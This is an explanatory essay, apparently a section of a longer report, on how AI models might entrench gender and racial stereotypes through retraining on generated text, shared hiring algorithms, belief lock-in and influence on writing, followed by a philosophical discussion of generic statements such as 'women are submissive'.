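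The main measure, the equal-opportunity gap, compares how often the model correctly identifies men's and women's professions from their biographies. The gap is averaged over the professions, with extra weight on large differences. Two other measures are standard tests of gender stereotypes. SoFA measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement changes with the group it mentions, and CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The table also includes MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%, and a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies.

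| Measure | After first training on human text | Seeded, round 5 | Few-shot, round 5 | Human text only, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity gap | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Stereotyped sentence more probable (CrowS-Pairs) | 58% | 56% | 59% | Not reported |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42% | 32% | 25% | 35% |

With seeded text, one bias score doubled and the equal-opportunity gap rose by almost half. The few-shot gap rose to 18.8 in the second round, then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, and it may have lost some of its stereotypes along with most of its knowledge. The CrowS-Pairs score barely changed in either version.

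Proskurina and colleagues call the pattern "fairness collapse" because they think bias grows before the model's general abilities fail. The first seeded round fits this description, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the knowledge score stayed the same. But the gap then stayed level for two rounds while the knowledge score dropped to 36%, and the gap jumped to 20.4 only after that. They also point out that the model got steadily better at predicting its training text. This is weak evidence that the model was still working well, because from the first round on it had generated much of that text itself, which probably made the text easier to predict.

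The model's general knowledge also declined in the control, which trained only on human biographies, so much of that decline came from training repeatedly on one small, narrow dataset. But the equal-opportunity gap stayed between 11 and 13 in the control, which suggests that the generated text caused the larger gaps. There is no such comparison for the score that doubled.

In another version, each round started from the original model, and only the generated text carried over. General knowledge then fell much less, to 39% with seeded text and 37% with few-shot, and the gap still ended at 17.9 and 18.9. This supports the claim better. With seeded text, though, nearly all of the increase in the gap came in the first round, so the bias was not compounding.

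The results for nurses show how unsteady the numbers are. When asked whether each biography described a nurse or a physician, the model at first recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female ones. After five rounds of seeded text, the difference was 43 points. But when each round started from the original model, the difference was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points in successive rounds. These results all come from one model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. After the start, the only human text it received was the opening words and examples.

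### Model collapse and the value of human data

Model collapse is the broader decline in models trained repeatedly on their own output. Rare cases disappear first. If one nurse in a hundred is a man, a random sample of 100 nurses contains no men about 37% of the time. A model trained on such a sample has no examples of male nurses to learn from, and a later model trained only on the first model's output can't recover them.

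Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, trained nine generations of image generators, each only on pictures made by the one before. They call this setup unrealistic and meant it as a worst case. Depending on a setting that controls how closely a picture must match its label, handwritten digits either stayed clear but came to look alike, or lost their shape. Some other sets of pictures kept getting worse, and some worsened at first and then stabilised.

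Language models trained on generated text lose variety too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare the process to a language passing from one generation of learners to the next. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on generated text for ten generations. Rare constructions disappeared before common ones, and regular word forms replaced irregular ones. They cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-training amplifies whatever tendencies a model started with. Because these findings concern grammar and style, they make it plausible that unusual people would also disappear from generated text, but they don't demonstrate it.

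Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied effects on social groups in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. When they trained a chain of image generators, each only on the previous one's images of celebrities, one gender eventually vanished from the images. They also built chains of classifiers, each trained on labels from the previous one. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the results became less fair between the two colour groups.

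It was hard to predict what would come to dominate the outputs. One chain of digit generators ended up producing shapes that resembled an 8, because an 8 looks like many digits laid on top of one another. The decline was also easy to miss, because each classifier appeared almost 100% accurate and nearly perfectly fair when checked against the labels its predecessor had supplied. Only a comparison with the original human data revealed the damage.

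Mixing in an equal share of real pictures greatly slowed the decline, even though Wyllie and colleagues let the real half change as well. People whom a system serves badly may stop using it and so stop contributing data. To imitate this, the researchers adjusted the real half of each new dataset to match the proportions in the previous model's predictions, whereas Taori and Hashimoto kept their human data fixed. The real pictures also carried forward some of the earlier models' unfairness.

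Proskurina and colleagues cite studies by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues, which found that keeping enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse. The worst results come from experiments in which each new round of model-generated data replaces all earlier data. On the web, new text accumulates alongside the old, and people keep writing. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the older material. A moderate, lasting exaggeration of some stereotypes is more plausible, and its size depends partly on how much of the new material comes from models.

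### How much of the web comes from AI models

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use heavily for training. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. Since January 2025 the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. The share was 33% for pages entirely in English and 17% for those with no English. It was highest, at 27.5%, on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local groups. It was 11.6% on the most prominent sites and about 6% on American government and university sites.

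Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, estimated a much lower share, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same detector, but Bestvater's team counted only pages with significant signs of AI writing, while Visokay and colleagues included edited text and corrected for the detector's mistakes. In one benchmark, the detector missed more than a quarter of the English text written entirely by models. The differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

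Old pages pull both figures down, since nobody could have written a page from 2015 with ChatGPT. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on more than a third. That estimate is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages record a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center, which published the study. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 were written mainly by models, Search Engine Journal reports. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 19% to 43% of prose passages in that year's mathematical papers, depending on the field.

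The limit in Taori and Hashimoto's formula depends on how much of the new material models write. If they write a third of it, the limit is 1.5 times the calibration error, and if they write half, it is twice the error. At these levels, feedback multiplies a model's exaggeration only modestly, so the amount each model exaggerates to begin with matters more. The calculation is rough because a page that a model has edited may still express its author's own ideas. Developers also filter the web and favour some sites over others before training, so the model-written share of a training set may be well below the share online.

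The share can also be much higher, because developers now use one model to write training material for another. Model output then enters the training data without being published first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such material tends to leave out uncommon perspectives, and that a model trained on it can exaggerate the biases of the model that wrote it. But developers can choose what the material contains, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents about well-behaved AI systems.

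*Position* (2026), which argues for closer study of how models change during training, treats it as an open question whether synthetic data compounds bias or merely makes it harder to detect. Each stage of training might strengthen a bias, leave it alone or weaken it. The paper finds a lack of studies that measure the connection between data imbalances and bias in the finished model across all of these stages, so the results for individual stages can't simply be added up.

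### What developers can do about it

The nurse and doctor example suggests the simplest remedy, which is for models to answer in proportion to their data instead of always giving the likeliest answer. Language models can do this by drawing words at random according to their predicted probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto also got beam search to behave more like sampling by training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its training text. The final number of quotation marks per passage fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, so the longer training is more useful for testing the theory than for building a product.

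Commercial pressure also works against sampling. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes settings that make an image generator's output more realistic but less varied. Users will usually prefer the more realistic picture. People who make several pictures will also tend to publish the one that looks best, so even a calibrated generator could leave a skewed set of pictures on the web.

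Developers can also watermark their models' output so that they can exclude it from later training data. Google began watermarking its machine translations years before ChatGPT, because its researchers worried that their translation program was learning from its own output. A company can recognise its own watermarks, but it may need a detector to find text from other companies' models, and detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Among web pages from before 2022, when hardly any came from language models, the detector that Visokay and colleagues relied on most would have flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. In a benchmark of other languages, it caught only 36% of AI-written text. A developer who filtered the web with it would discard a lot of human writing by bilingual communities and keep most of the AI-written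 text in other languages.

Watermarks and detectors can't filter out bias that people have absorbed from AI. If someone has learned from a chatbot to picture financial managers as white men, and then writes a story about one without AI help, the story is still human-written text.

Keeping human data is the best-supported protection against collapse, and text from before 2022 is almost free of model output. But a model that learns mainly from an archive ending in 2021 will go on describing the jobs and attitudes of that year and earlier after these have changed. Developers who rely on such an archive to prevent amplification may therefore slow a stereotype's decline. To avoid this they need new human writing, which is becoming harder to separate from AI text. Favouring prominent sites and those of governments and universities would help, since they contain less AI text, but would also leave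 out many of the small businesses, local groups and private individuals who write for the web.

Developers can also filter examples, whatever their origin. Guo and colleagues compared two filters that each kept 70% of the generated text. Keeping the best 70% stopped the models from losing the systematic link between a sentence's structure and its meaning, but keeping a random 70% didn't. The first filter measured quality by whether another model could answer questions about a passage, summarise it and rate it as consistent. A clear and consistent biography of a stereotypical nurse would pass easily, so such a filter may preserve the quality of the language without reducing the bias.

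Wyllie and colleagues selected training examples for balance directly. For each small batch, they drew about a quarter more examples than they needed and tried to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label, such as women labelled attractive and men labelled attractive. This made the chains of classifiers fairer on three of their four image datasets. It failed on the fourth, which covered seven racial groups, because the generator had produced too few usable faces from six of them to fill the quotas.

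Chen and colleagues recommend filtering for bias whether or not a collection contains generated pictures, since the original pictures may be more biased than the generated ones. Someone still has to decide the right proportions. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas but say that no mix is neutral. Developers could instead aim to match the actual workforce, so that a model describes women in each job as often as women hold it, but *Position* notes that they don't know what share of women in the training data would produce that result.

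## How strong the whole loop is

If developers don't get the proportions right, models may keep nudging people towards a stereotype that other influences are weakening. Even a small nudge can matter over decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stereotype loses 5% of its strength every year, which halves it in about 13.5 years. If model output restores 3% a year, halving takes about 34 years, and after 30 years the stereotype has 55% of its original strength instead of 21%. A stereotype can become entrenched this way without ever growing.

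The 3% here is a share of the stereotype's current strength. Models that learned from an old archive might instead add the same amount every year, however far the stereotype had faded. If that amount were 3% of the stereotype's original strength, the stereotype would stop fading at 60% of that strength, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss. The true effect could also be close to zero, or negative if models are less stereotyped than the people who use them.

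### A few models in place of many people

Recruiters held stereotypes before they used software, but their quirks vary from one recruiter to another. When many organisations rely on the same model or on similar ones, they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Computer scientists call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

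Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

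In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Under a standard formula, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three models were equivalent to about 1.2. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of a single model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

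*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement is too much depends on what it is compared with. If a question invites a particular mistake, people answering independently would make the same mistake too. Stereotypes are somewhat like such mistakes, since by definition many people share them. Replacing human recruiters with one model therefore changes less when the bias is a common stereotype than when it is peculiar to one person. It can still make a common bias universal. If six in ten recruiters hold a stereotype, an applicant has a fair chance with the other four, but not if all ten use the same model and it has learned the stereotype.

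### Repeated rejection

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this with real applications. It used records from pymetrics, whose software screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already in the job from random players, and the model scored applicants by how they had played. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so a second employer's model would usually score the same results.

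Among people who applied for ten positions, the software advised against 4% every time, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated people applying more widely, and found that they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which did not all use the same screening software. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance predicts.

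The software's overall figures looked fair by the usual American rule of thumb that each group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. But Black applicants fell significantly below the four-fifths line for about one position in ten, and 31% of them applied for at least one of those positions. The records can't show whether a stereotype caused these gaps. The models scored games, and a language model reading résumés might behave differently.

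Kim and colleagues simulated that case. Twenty firms hiring for the same job each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random selection would have left out fewer than 1%. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, in which case even perfect judges would all have rejected them.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down the list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. This is a good reply to the worry that monoculture creates unemployment, but it is less reassuring about stereotypes because it leaves open who the ten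 will be. Hedden and Raghavan say that depends on the algorithm. A shared algorithm that ranked every member of a group last would shut the group out, but one without such an extreme bias would not, and several different algorithms might still shut it out by bad luck.

### Fewer exceptions to learn from

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about learning. If an employer always picks whoever looks best on past results, and its first few hires from an unfamiliar group happen to do badly, it will stop hiring from that group and never discover that those hires were atypical. If this happens to one employer in five, the chance that ten employers all give up on the group is about one in ten million when they learn separately, but one in five when they all rely on one shared record.

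Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this for a choice between two options. Given enough time, people who learn in separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that shows which option is better. They also simulate a job market with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which two firms cannot hire the same person at once. Firms that start with separate information again do better than firms that all start with the same, equally limited information.

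However, a shared system that started with all the separate firms' information made better hires than they did and learned about as much. Large platforms such as LinkedIn and Netflix also deliberately show some less promising options to learn more about them. Monoculture is therefore most likely to preserve a mistaken stereotype when the shared system has no more information than each judge it replaced and never experiments. Even then, separate learners help only if someone notices the employer whose results contradict everyone else's.

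### The lock-in hypothesis

In the cases so far, the shared system made decisions about people. Chatbots also tell people things, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could eventually fix a whole population's beliefs in place. "Lock-in" here means that a belief becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives shrink or vanish, which is a much stronger claim than entrenchment.

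In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and tells the AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the system, so they count their own beliefs twice. They then tell the system their new, more confident beliefs, and it combines everyone's beliefs again.

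The outcome depends on how much weight the users and the AI system give to each other's stated beliefs. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they converge on something false, because the echoed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. With 100 users, beliefs converge on something false if both weights are just above 0.1.

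The model makes lock-in look easier than it probably is, because its users never talk to one another or realise that they are hearing their own views repeated. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. The model also doesn't predict that an existing stereotype would become fixed, since the error that does comes from chance in the early observations.

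Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both the adviser and 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up with similar opinions near one end of the range. The researchers also measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in real users' messages, using about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over a year.

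Ideas in messages to GPT-4 became less varied, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo became more varied. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates the researchers could study. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two did so reliably. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence also concerns only the range of ideas, which can narrow without becoming more stereotyped.

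People can also stop using AI, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* leaves out of its equations. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model users who decide how much effort to spend getting an AI system to write what they want. People with ordinary tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes find it easier to do the work themselves. When developers train the system on the results, the output can become more and more alike if everyone has to use it. If people can opt out, variety never falls below a certain level, because the work done without AI by people with the most unusual tastes goes into the next round of training. Castro and colleagues are less optimistic about a biased system, because its bias affects what users produce even when they try to correct it.

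### Writing and speech

There is better evidence that AI help makes people's writing more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who used it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how much to use it, so people without strong opinions may have used it more.

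Their other test avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three companies' models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and changed their essays in different ways, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, regardless of company. This happened even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. After a grammar edit, the essay said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America wasn't ready.

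Such convergence may stop well short of uniformity. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models each writer as settling on a mixture of a preferred style and the AI system's style. If every writer gives the AI style a weight of 40%, the differences between writers shrink to 60% of their original size and stay there. Retraining the system on what they write changes the style they share but doesn't bring them closer together. The differences vanish only if writers give up their own preferences completely.

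Some of the models' vocabulary has also reached speech. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted talk since ChatGPT's release. In experiments, people also picked up a chatbot's word choices after brief contact with it. The spread can also reverse, as when "delve" became much rarer in scientific abstracts after people learned that ChatGPT overused it.

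People can use the same words without sharing the same stereotypes. Two managers who both say "delve" can disagree about whether mothers make reliable employees. Liapis and Panagopoulos rank the possible effects of AI on language by depth, from words through phrases and arguments to concepts. They find substantial evidence of changes in words, some short-term experimental evidence about arguments, and none yet about concepts. The vocabulary studies do show that a model's word choices can carry over into what people say without its help. A stereotype could spread the same way, and so could a model's habit of avoiding stereotypes.

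### Why the effect may be small

Stereotypes had many sources of support before chatbots existed. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how schools, journals and courts sustain some ideas and practices by making rules and deciding what is acceptable. A school that always rings the mother, or a law that gives parental leave mainly to mothers, can sustain the expectation that mothers look after children, even without language models. If such institutions are the main reason stereotypes persist, correcting every model would make little difference.

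Measured stereotypes have nevertheless changed a great deal. In *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, Alice Eagly and colleagues (2020) combined 16 American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018. The share of people who said men and women were equally intelligent rose from 35% in 1946 to 86% in 2018. This happened during decades of films and advertisements full of traditional roles, so repetition alone doesn't preserve a stereotype. But over the same period, people became more likely to see women as the more affectionate and emotional sex, and the belief that men are more ambitious and assertive hardly changed.

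Biased models have shifted people's judgements in experiments, but Spiro found no clear evidence that models influenced experienced forecasters. The study checked whether human forecasts moved towards the models' on 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. They did, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning more about the events. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Spiro also found that people's errors resembled the models' more before ChatGPT's release than after, which suggests that the models learned those errors from people. However, that comparison covers only five topics, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

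Developers can also act much faster than a society can, because one update changes a model's answers for all its users, whereas a country's managers have to change their minds one at a time. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when it emerges from many. These advantages only help if someone looks for the bias and has a reason to remove it, and a careless update would spread just as quickly as a good one. An update also doesn't remove text from earlier models that has already been published, and training a model to give egalitarian answers to direct questions can leave its other associations in place.

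### What it takes to blame the models

To say that AI models have entrenched a stereotype, researchers have to know how it would have changed without them. A stereotype that weakened after 2022 might have weakened faster without AI, and one that grew stronger might have done so anyway, as the belief that women are more affectionate did before chatbots existed. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe ways to estimate what would have happened without AI. Researchers can extend the earlier trend, or compare places and professions that adopted AI at different rates. Neither method is foolproof, because many other things have changed since 2022, and people who adopt AI early differ from those who don't.

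The illustration at the start of this section shows how hard the effect would be to detect. Suppose 40% of people hold the stereotype. After one year, 38% would hold it without the models and 39.2% with them. A survey would need about 26,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After ten years, the figures would be 24% and 33%, and the survey would need only about 400 people in each group. But by then it might be impossible to find a comparison group that the models hadn't influenced, since even people who never use a chatbot talk to people who do and read what they write.

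The loop's strength is also hard to measure because social scientists often track stereotypes through word associations in large collections of text, and models now write some of that text. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, call AI both a mirror of culture and an engine that changes it. A researcher who found more stereotypes on the web in 2026 than in 2021 would need to check whether people had changed or only the share of text written by models. Surveys and observations of how people treat one another are less affected by this problem.

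Even a good comparison would not detect models partly replacing people as the source of a stereotype. If models only supply the stereotyped sentences that people would have written themselves, the stereotype is no stronger than it would have been. But software is then helping to sustain it, and could continue to do so after people lose interest. Liapis and Panagopoulos note that only records of where text came from could reveal this change.

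None of these studies follows a social stereotype around the full loop, from a model's output to people's beliefs and behaviour, then into new data and a later model. Qiu and colleagues come closest in one respect, because they studied real users and successive models, but they measured the variety of ideas and couldn't confirm that users' messages had shaped the updates. Bommasani and colleagues observed real recommendations but didn't follow what happened to the applicants afterwards. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad faces stopped before any retraining and didn't involve a social stereotype.

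## Whether a stereotype that has come true may simply be repeated

Suppose researchers traced a stereotype through the whole feedback loop and found that people had made it true by acting on it. A chatbot that repeated it would be giving accurate information, and a developer who prevented this might seem to be hiding the facts. Haslanger (2010), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, considers the same problem for ordinary speakers. She grants that where men dominate, women are more submissive than men, and that people there are justified in believing this, but she still denies the generic claim that women are submissive.

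### Denying a sentence that seems true

"Women are submissive" is a generic, a sentence that speaks of a kind without saying how many of its members it covers. Haslanger's argument about such sentences runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who says that tigers have stripes normally suggests that tigers have them because of what it is to be a tiger. In the same way, "women are submissive" suggests that women submit because of what it is to be a woman.
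2. If nobody objects, the suggestion enters the common ground, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's term for what people in a conversation take for granted.
3. The suggestion is false. Where women do defer to men, the explanation lies in the social relations they live in.
4. A speaker can deny a sentence in order to reject what it suggests, without disputing what it literally says.
5. So it is right to deny that women are submissive, even where most of them are.

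Linguists call the kind of denial in step 4 metalinguistic negation. A standard example is "He's not meeting a woman, he's meeting his wife!" The wife is a woman, but the speaker is rejecting the hint of an affair.

Dobermans are a less political example. People expect the breed to have pointy ears and crop puppies' ears to meet the breed standard, so adult Dobermans typically do have pointy ears. Someone who says "Dobermans have pointy ears" is right about how the adult dogs look, but a listener who didn't know about cropping would conclude that the ears grow that way.

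Haslanger would deny that women are submissive even if every woman were, because submissiveness would still not be part of women's nature. She also doubts that most women are submissive. Women can be more submissive than men on average even if most women are not submissive. Other stereotypes can be rejected on the facts alone. Someone who says that Black people are violent may, when challenged, fall back on the claim that most Black people are violent, which is false.

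People easily accept the suggestion about women's nature because they see the pattern everywhere. Haslanger quotes the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who wrote that "the more inequality is pervasive, the more it is simply 'there.'" More evidence of a pattern can therefore make it look like part of women's nature rather than a result of how people act. MacKinnon concludes that women cannot properly understand their situation without knowing that it could be different. On Haslanger's reading, generics make this harder to see because they lead people to treat a regularity produced by their own practices as natural.

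In another paper, Haslanger describes how people then tend to take what is statistically normal to be natural, and what is natural to be what ought to happen. If people think it natural for mothers to stay at home with their babies, a mother who goes out to work seems to them to be doing something wrong. The infant-care ratings that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave mothers fit this pattern, since they were even higher on questions about what a caregiver *should* do.

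### Whether generics are to blame

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has an account of why generics might have this power. They are not loose statistics. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't, while "books are paperbacks" is false although most books are. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does. Leslie thinks generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, and distinguishes three kinds:

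- Characteristic generics describe what a good example of the kind is like, as in "tigers have stripes".
- Striking generics warn of something dangerous that some members do and the rest would do in the right circumstances, as in the case of the mosquitoes.
- Majority generics merely report what is common, as in "cars have radios".

"Women are submissive" could be a majority generic, meaning that most women are submissive, or a characteristic generic, describing what a proper woman is like. This ambiguity makes the sentence hard to argue with, because a speaker can defend the first meaning with statistics and then let listeners assume the second.

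In a 2012 experiment, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek read adults and young children a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. Some heard generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", and others heard "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees". Those who heard generics were more likely to essentialise Zarpies, which means treating them as having a hidden nature that makes them what they are. For example, they were more likely to think that a Zarpie adopted by other people would still take after its birth mother. In a further experiment, the psychologists led parents to essentialise Zarpies, and the parents then used more than twice as many generics when discussing Zarpies with their children. Essentialist beliefs can thus lead parents to use generics, which can pass those beliefs to their children in a small feedback loop.

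Wodak and Leslie (2017) apply the idea to a father who tells his children that the maid hasn't come to work because Black people are unreliable. They argue that his remark conveys that Black and white people are essentially different, that this difference makes Black people unreliable, and that it explains the maid's absence. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie suggest that even a compliment such as "Girls are great at math" can teach children that girls and boys are fundamentally different kinds of people.

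Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, objects that other sentences do the same damage as generics. A shopkeeper told Saul that "Many Asian men are abusive to women". This isn't a generic, and it is true, since many men of every ethnicity are abusive. But the shopkeeper had no reason to mention ethnicity unless she thought it relevant, so the remark suggested that it was. A remark about one abusive Asian man would suggest the same. News reports that give a mugger's race only when the mugger is Black don't generalise, yet Saul thinks they teach people to associate Black men with crime.

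Saul also pointed out that most of the experiments compared "Zarpies" with "this Zarpie", so they couldn't show whether "most Zarpies" would have had the same effect as the generic. Hoicka, Saul and colleagues later made that comparison. Both wordings led adults to expect that a new Zarpie would behave like the others, but neither led them to essentialise Zarpies. In contrast, Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025), in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, found that people essentialised invented groups more after reading generics about them than after reading quantified statements or statements about individuals.

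In the review *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues say the disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure essentialising. They discuss a study by Noyes and Keil that separated two beliefs other researchers had often combined. Generics strongly encouraged the belief that members of a group are basically alike, but encouraged belief in an internal cause much less, and mainly when the trait was biological, such as growing beards.

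Two experiments also cast doubt on Leslie's claim that people generalise especially fast about danger. In one, people heard that an invented creature loves to play with either fire or toys. Those who heard about fire were less inclined to expect the same of the next creature of that kind. In the other, dangerous traits made people more willing to accept generics about animals and objects, but not about human groups.

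A developer who trained a chatbot to replace "women are" with "most women are" might therefore gain nothing. The rule could also remove useful sentences, such as Saul's examples "Black people face discrimination" and "Boys like pink too". Haslanger faces a similar problem, because on her account "women are oppressed" seems to suggest that women are oppressed by nature. She mainly replies that the context normally cancels this suggestion, since people who say the sentence are usually criticising the oppression. She also considers accepting the suggestion, because oppression is part of what it is to occupy the social position of a woman, but she isn't convinced that this works.

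Saul would have people ask for the evidence behind any claim that mentions a group, rather than avoid generics. They would ask how many cases the speaker knows of, out of how many people, and whether the trait is more common in this group than in others. A chatbot could answer these questions in the same reply as the claim.

### Denying the sentence or adding the cause

A denial without an explanation is easy to misunderstand. If a chatbot says only that women are not more submissive than men, a user who has seen many women defer to their husbands may conclude that it is wrong or dishonest. The denial about the man and his wife works because the speaker immediately explains what was wrong with the original sentence. But if the chatbot explains, for instance, that women defer more where men control the money, it has already rejected the false suggestion without denying the pattern, and the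 denial adds little.

Haslanger's discussion of another example supports this. As a vegetarian, she denies that cows are food, but she says she would not deny that "cows are food, given existing social practices". Adding the qualification lets a speaker state the same fact while making clear that the practices could change.

Experiments with invented groups support stating the cause along with the stereotype. In several that Neufeld and colleagues describe, Vasilyeva, Lombrozo and others told people that children in one group play a particular ball game. When the description hinted that the children's surroundings were responsible, adults and even five-year-olds could easily explain the pattern that way. Without such hints, most people explained it by something about the children themselves. A later study found that the hints also made child participants less likely to essentialise the group.

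Explaining a stereotype by social conditions may work less well for real groups than for invented ones. Shapira and colleagues gave people generic statements about invented groups or real ones, such as Mexican immigrants, and sometimes added such an explanation. It reduced essentialising for the invented groups but slightly increased it for the real ones. Perhaps people already have their own explanation for a familiar stereotype and take the new statement mainly as confirmation that the pattern exists, but the experiment didn't test this. The result matters because people ask chatbots about real groups. A reply that gives the cause is more informative than one that omits it, but nobody has shown that it weakens the stereotype.

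In *Criticizing Social Reality from Within*, Stahl (2014) worries more broadly that Haslanger's approach is too individualist. He imagines philosophers who sincerely believe that women are as good at philosophy as men, but who work in a department where people routinely infer someone's ability from their gender and nobody objects. This inference is part of the department's shared practice, which rests on rules, procedures and material arrangements as well as beliefs. A member who privately changed their understanding of "woman" would differ from their colleagues but leave the practice unchanged. Correcting a chatbot's sentences could fail in the same way, because a user might accept the correction and then fill in a school form with room for only one contact number.

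Haslanger concedes much of this, saying that habits of perception often don't change in response to argument and that "thought can never replace action". In her view, the point of exposing the false suggestion is to make people ask questions they otherwise wouldn't. Someone who thinks that women submit by nature, for example, has no reason to wonder whether the arrangement is fair.

### What accuracy can and cannot settle

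Defenders of repeating a stereotype also argue that stereotypes are often good information. Jussim, who holds that teachers' expectations mostly reflect reality, says the same of many stereotypes about groups. Researchers usually test this by asking people to estimate something measurable, such as the share of a group that finishes college, and comparing the answers with official figures. Jussim counts an estimate as accurate if it falls within ten percentage points of the true figure. He also uses correlations to measure whether people know which differences are larger. He concludes that, by these standards, many racial and gender stereotypes in the United States are fairly accurate, while stereotypes about national character mostly are not.

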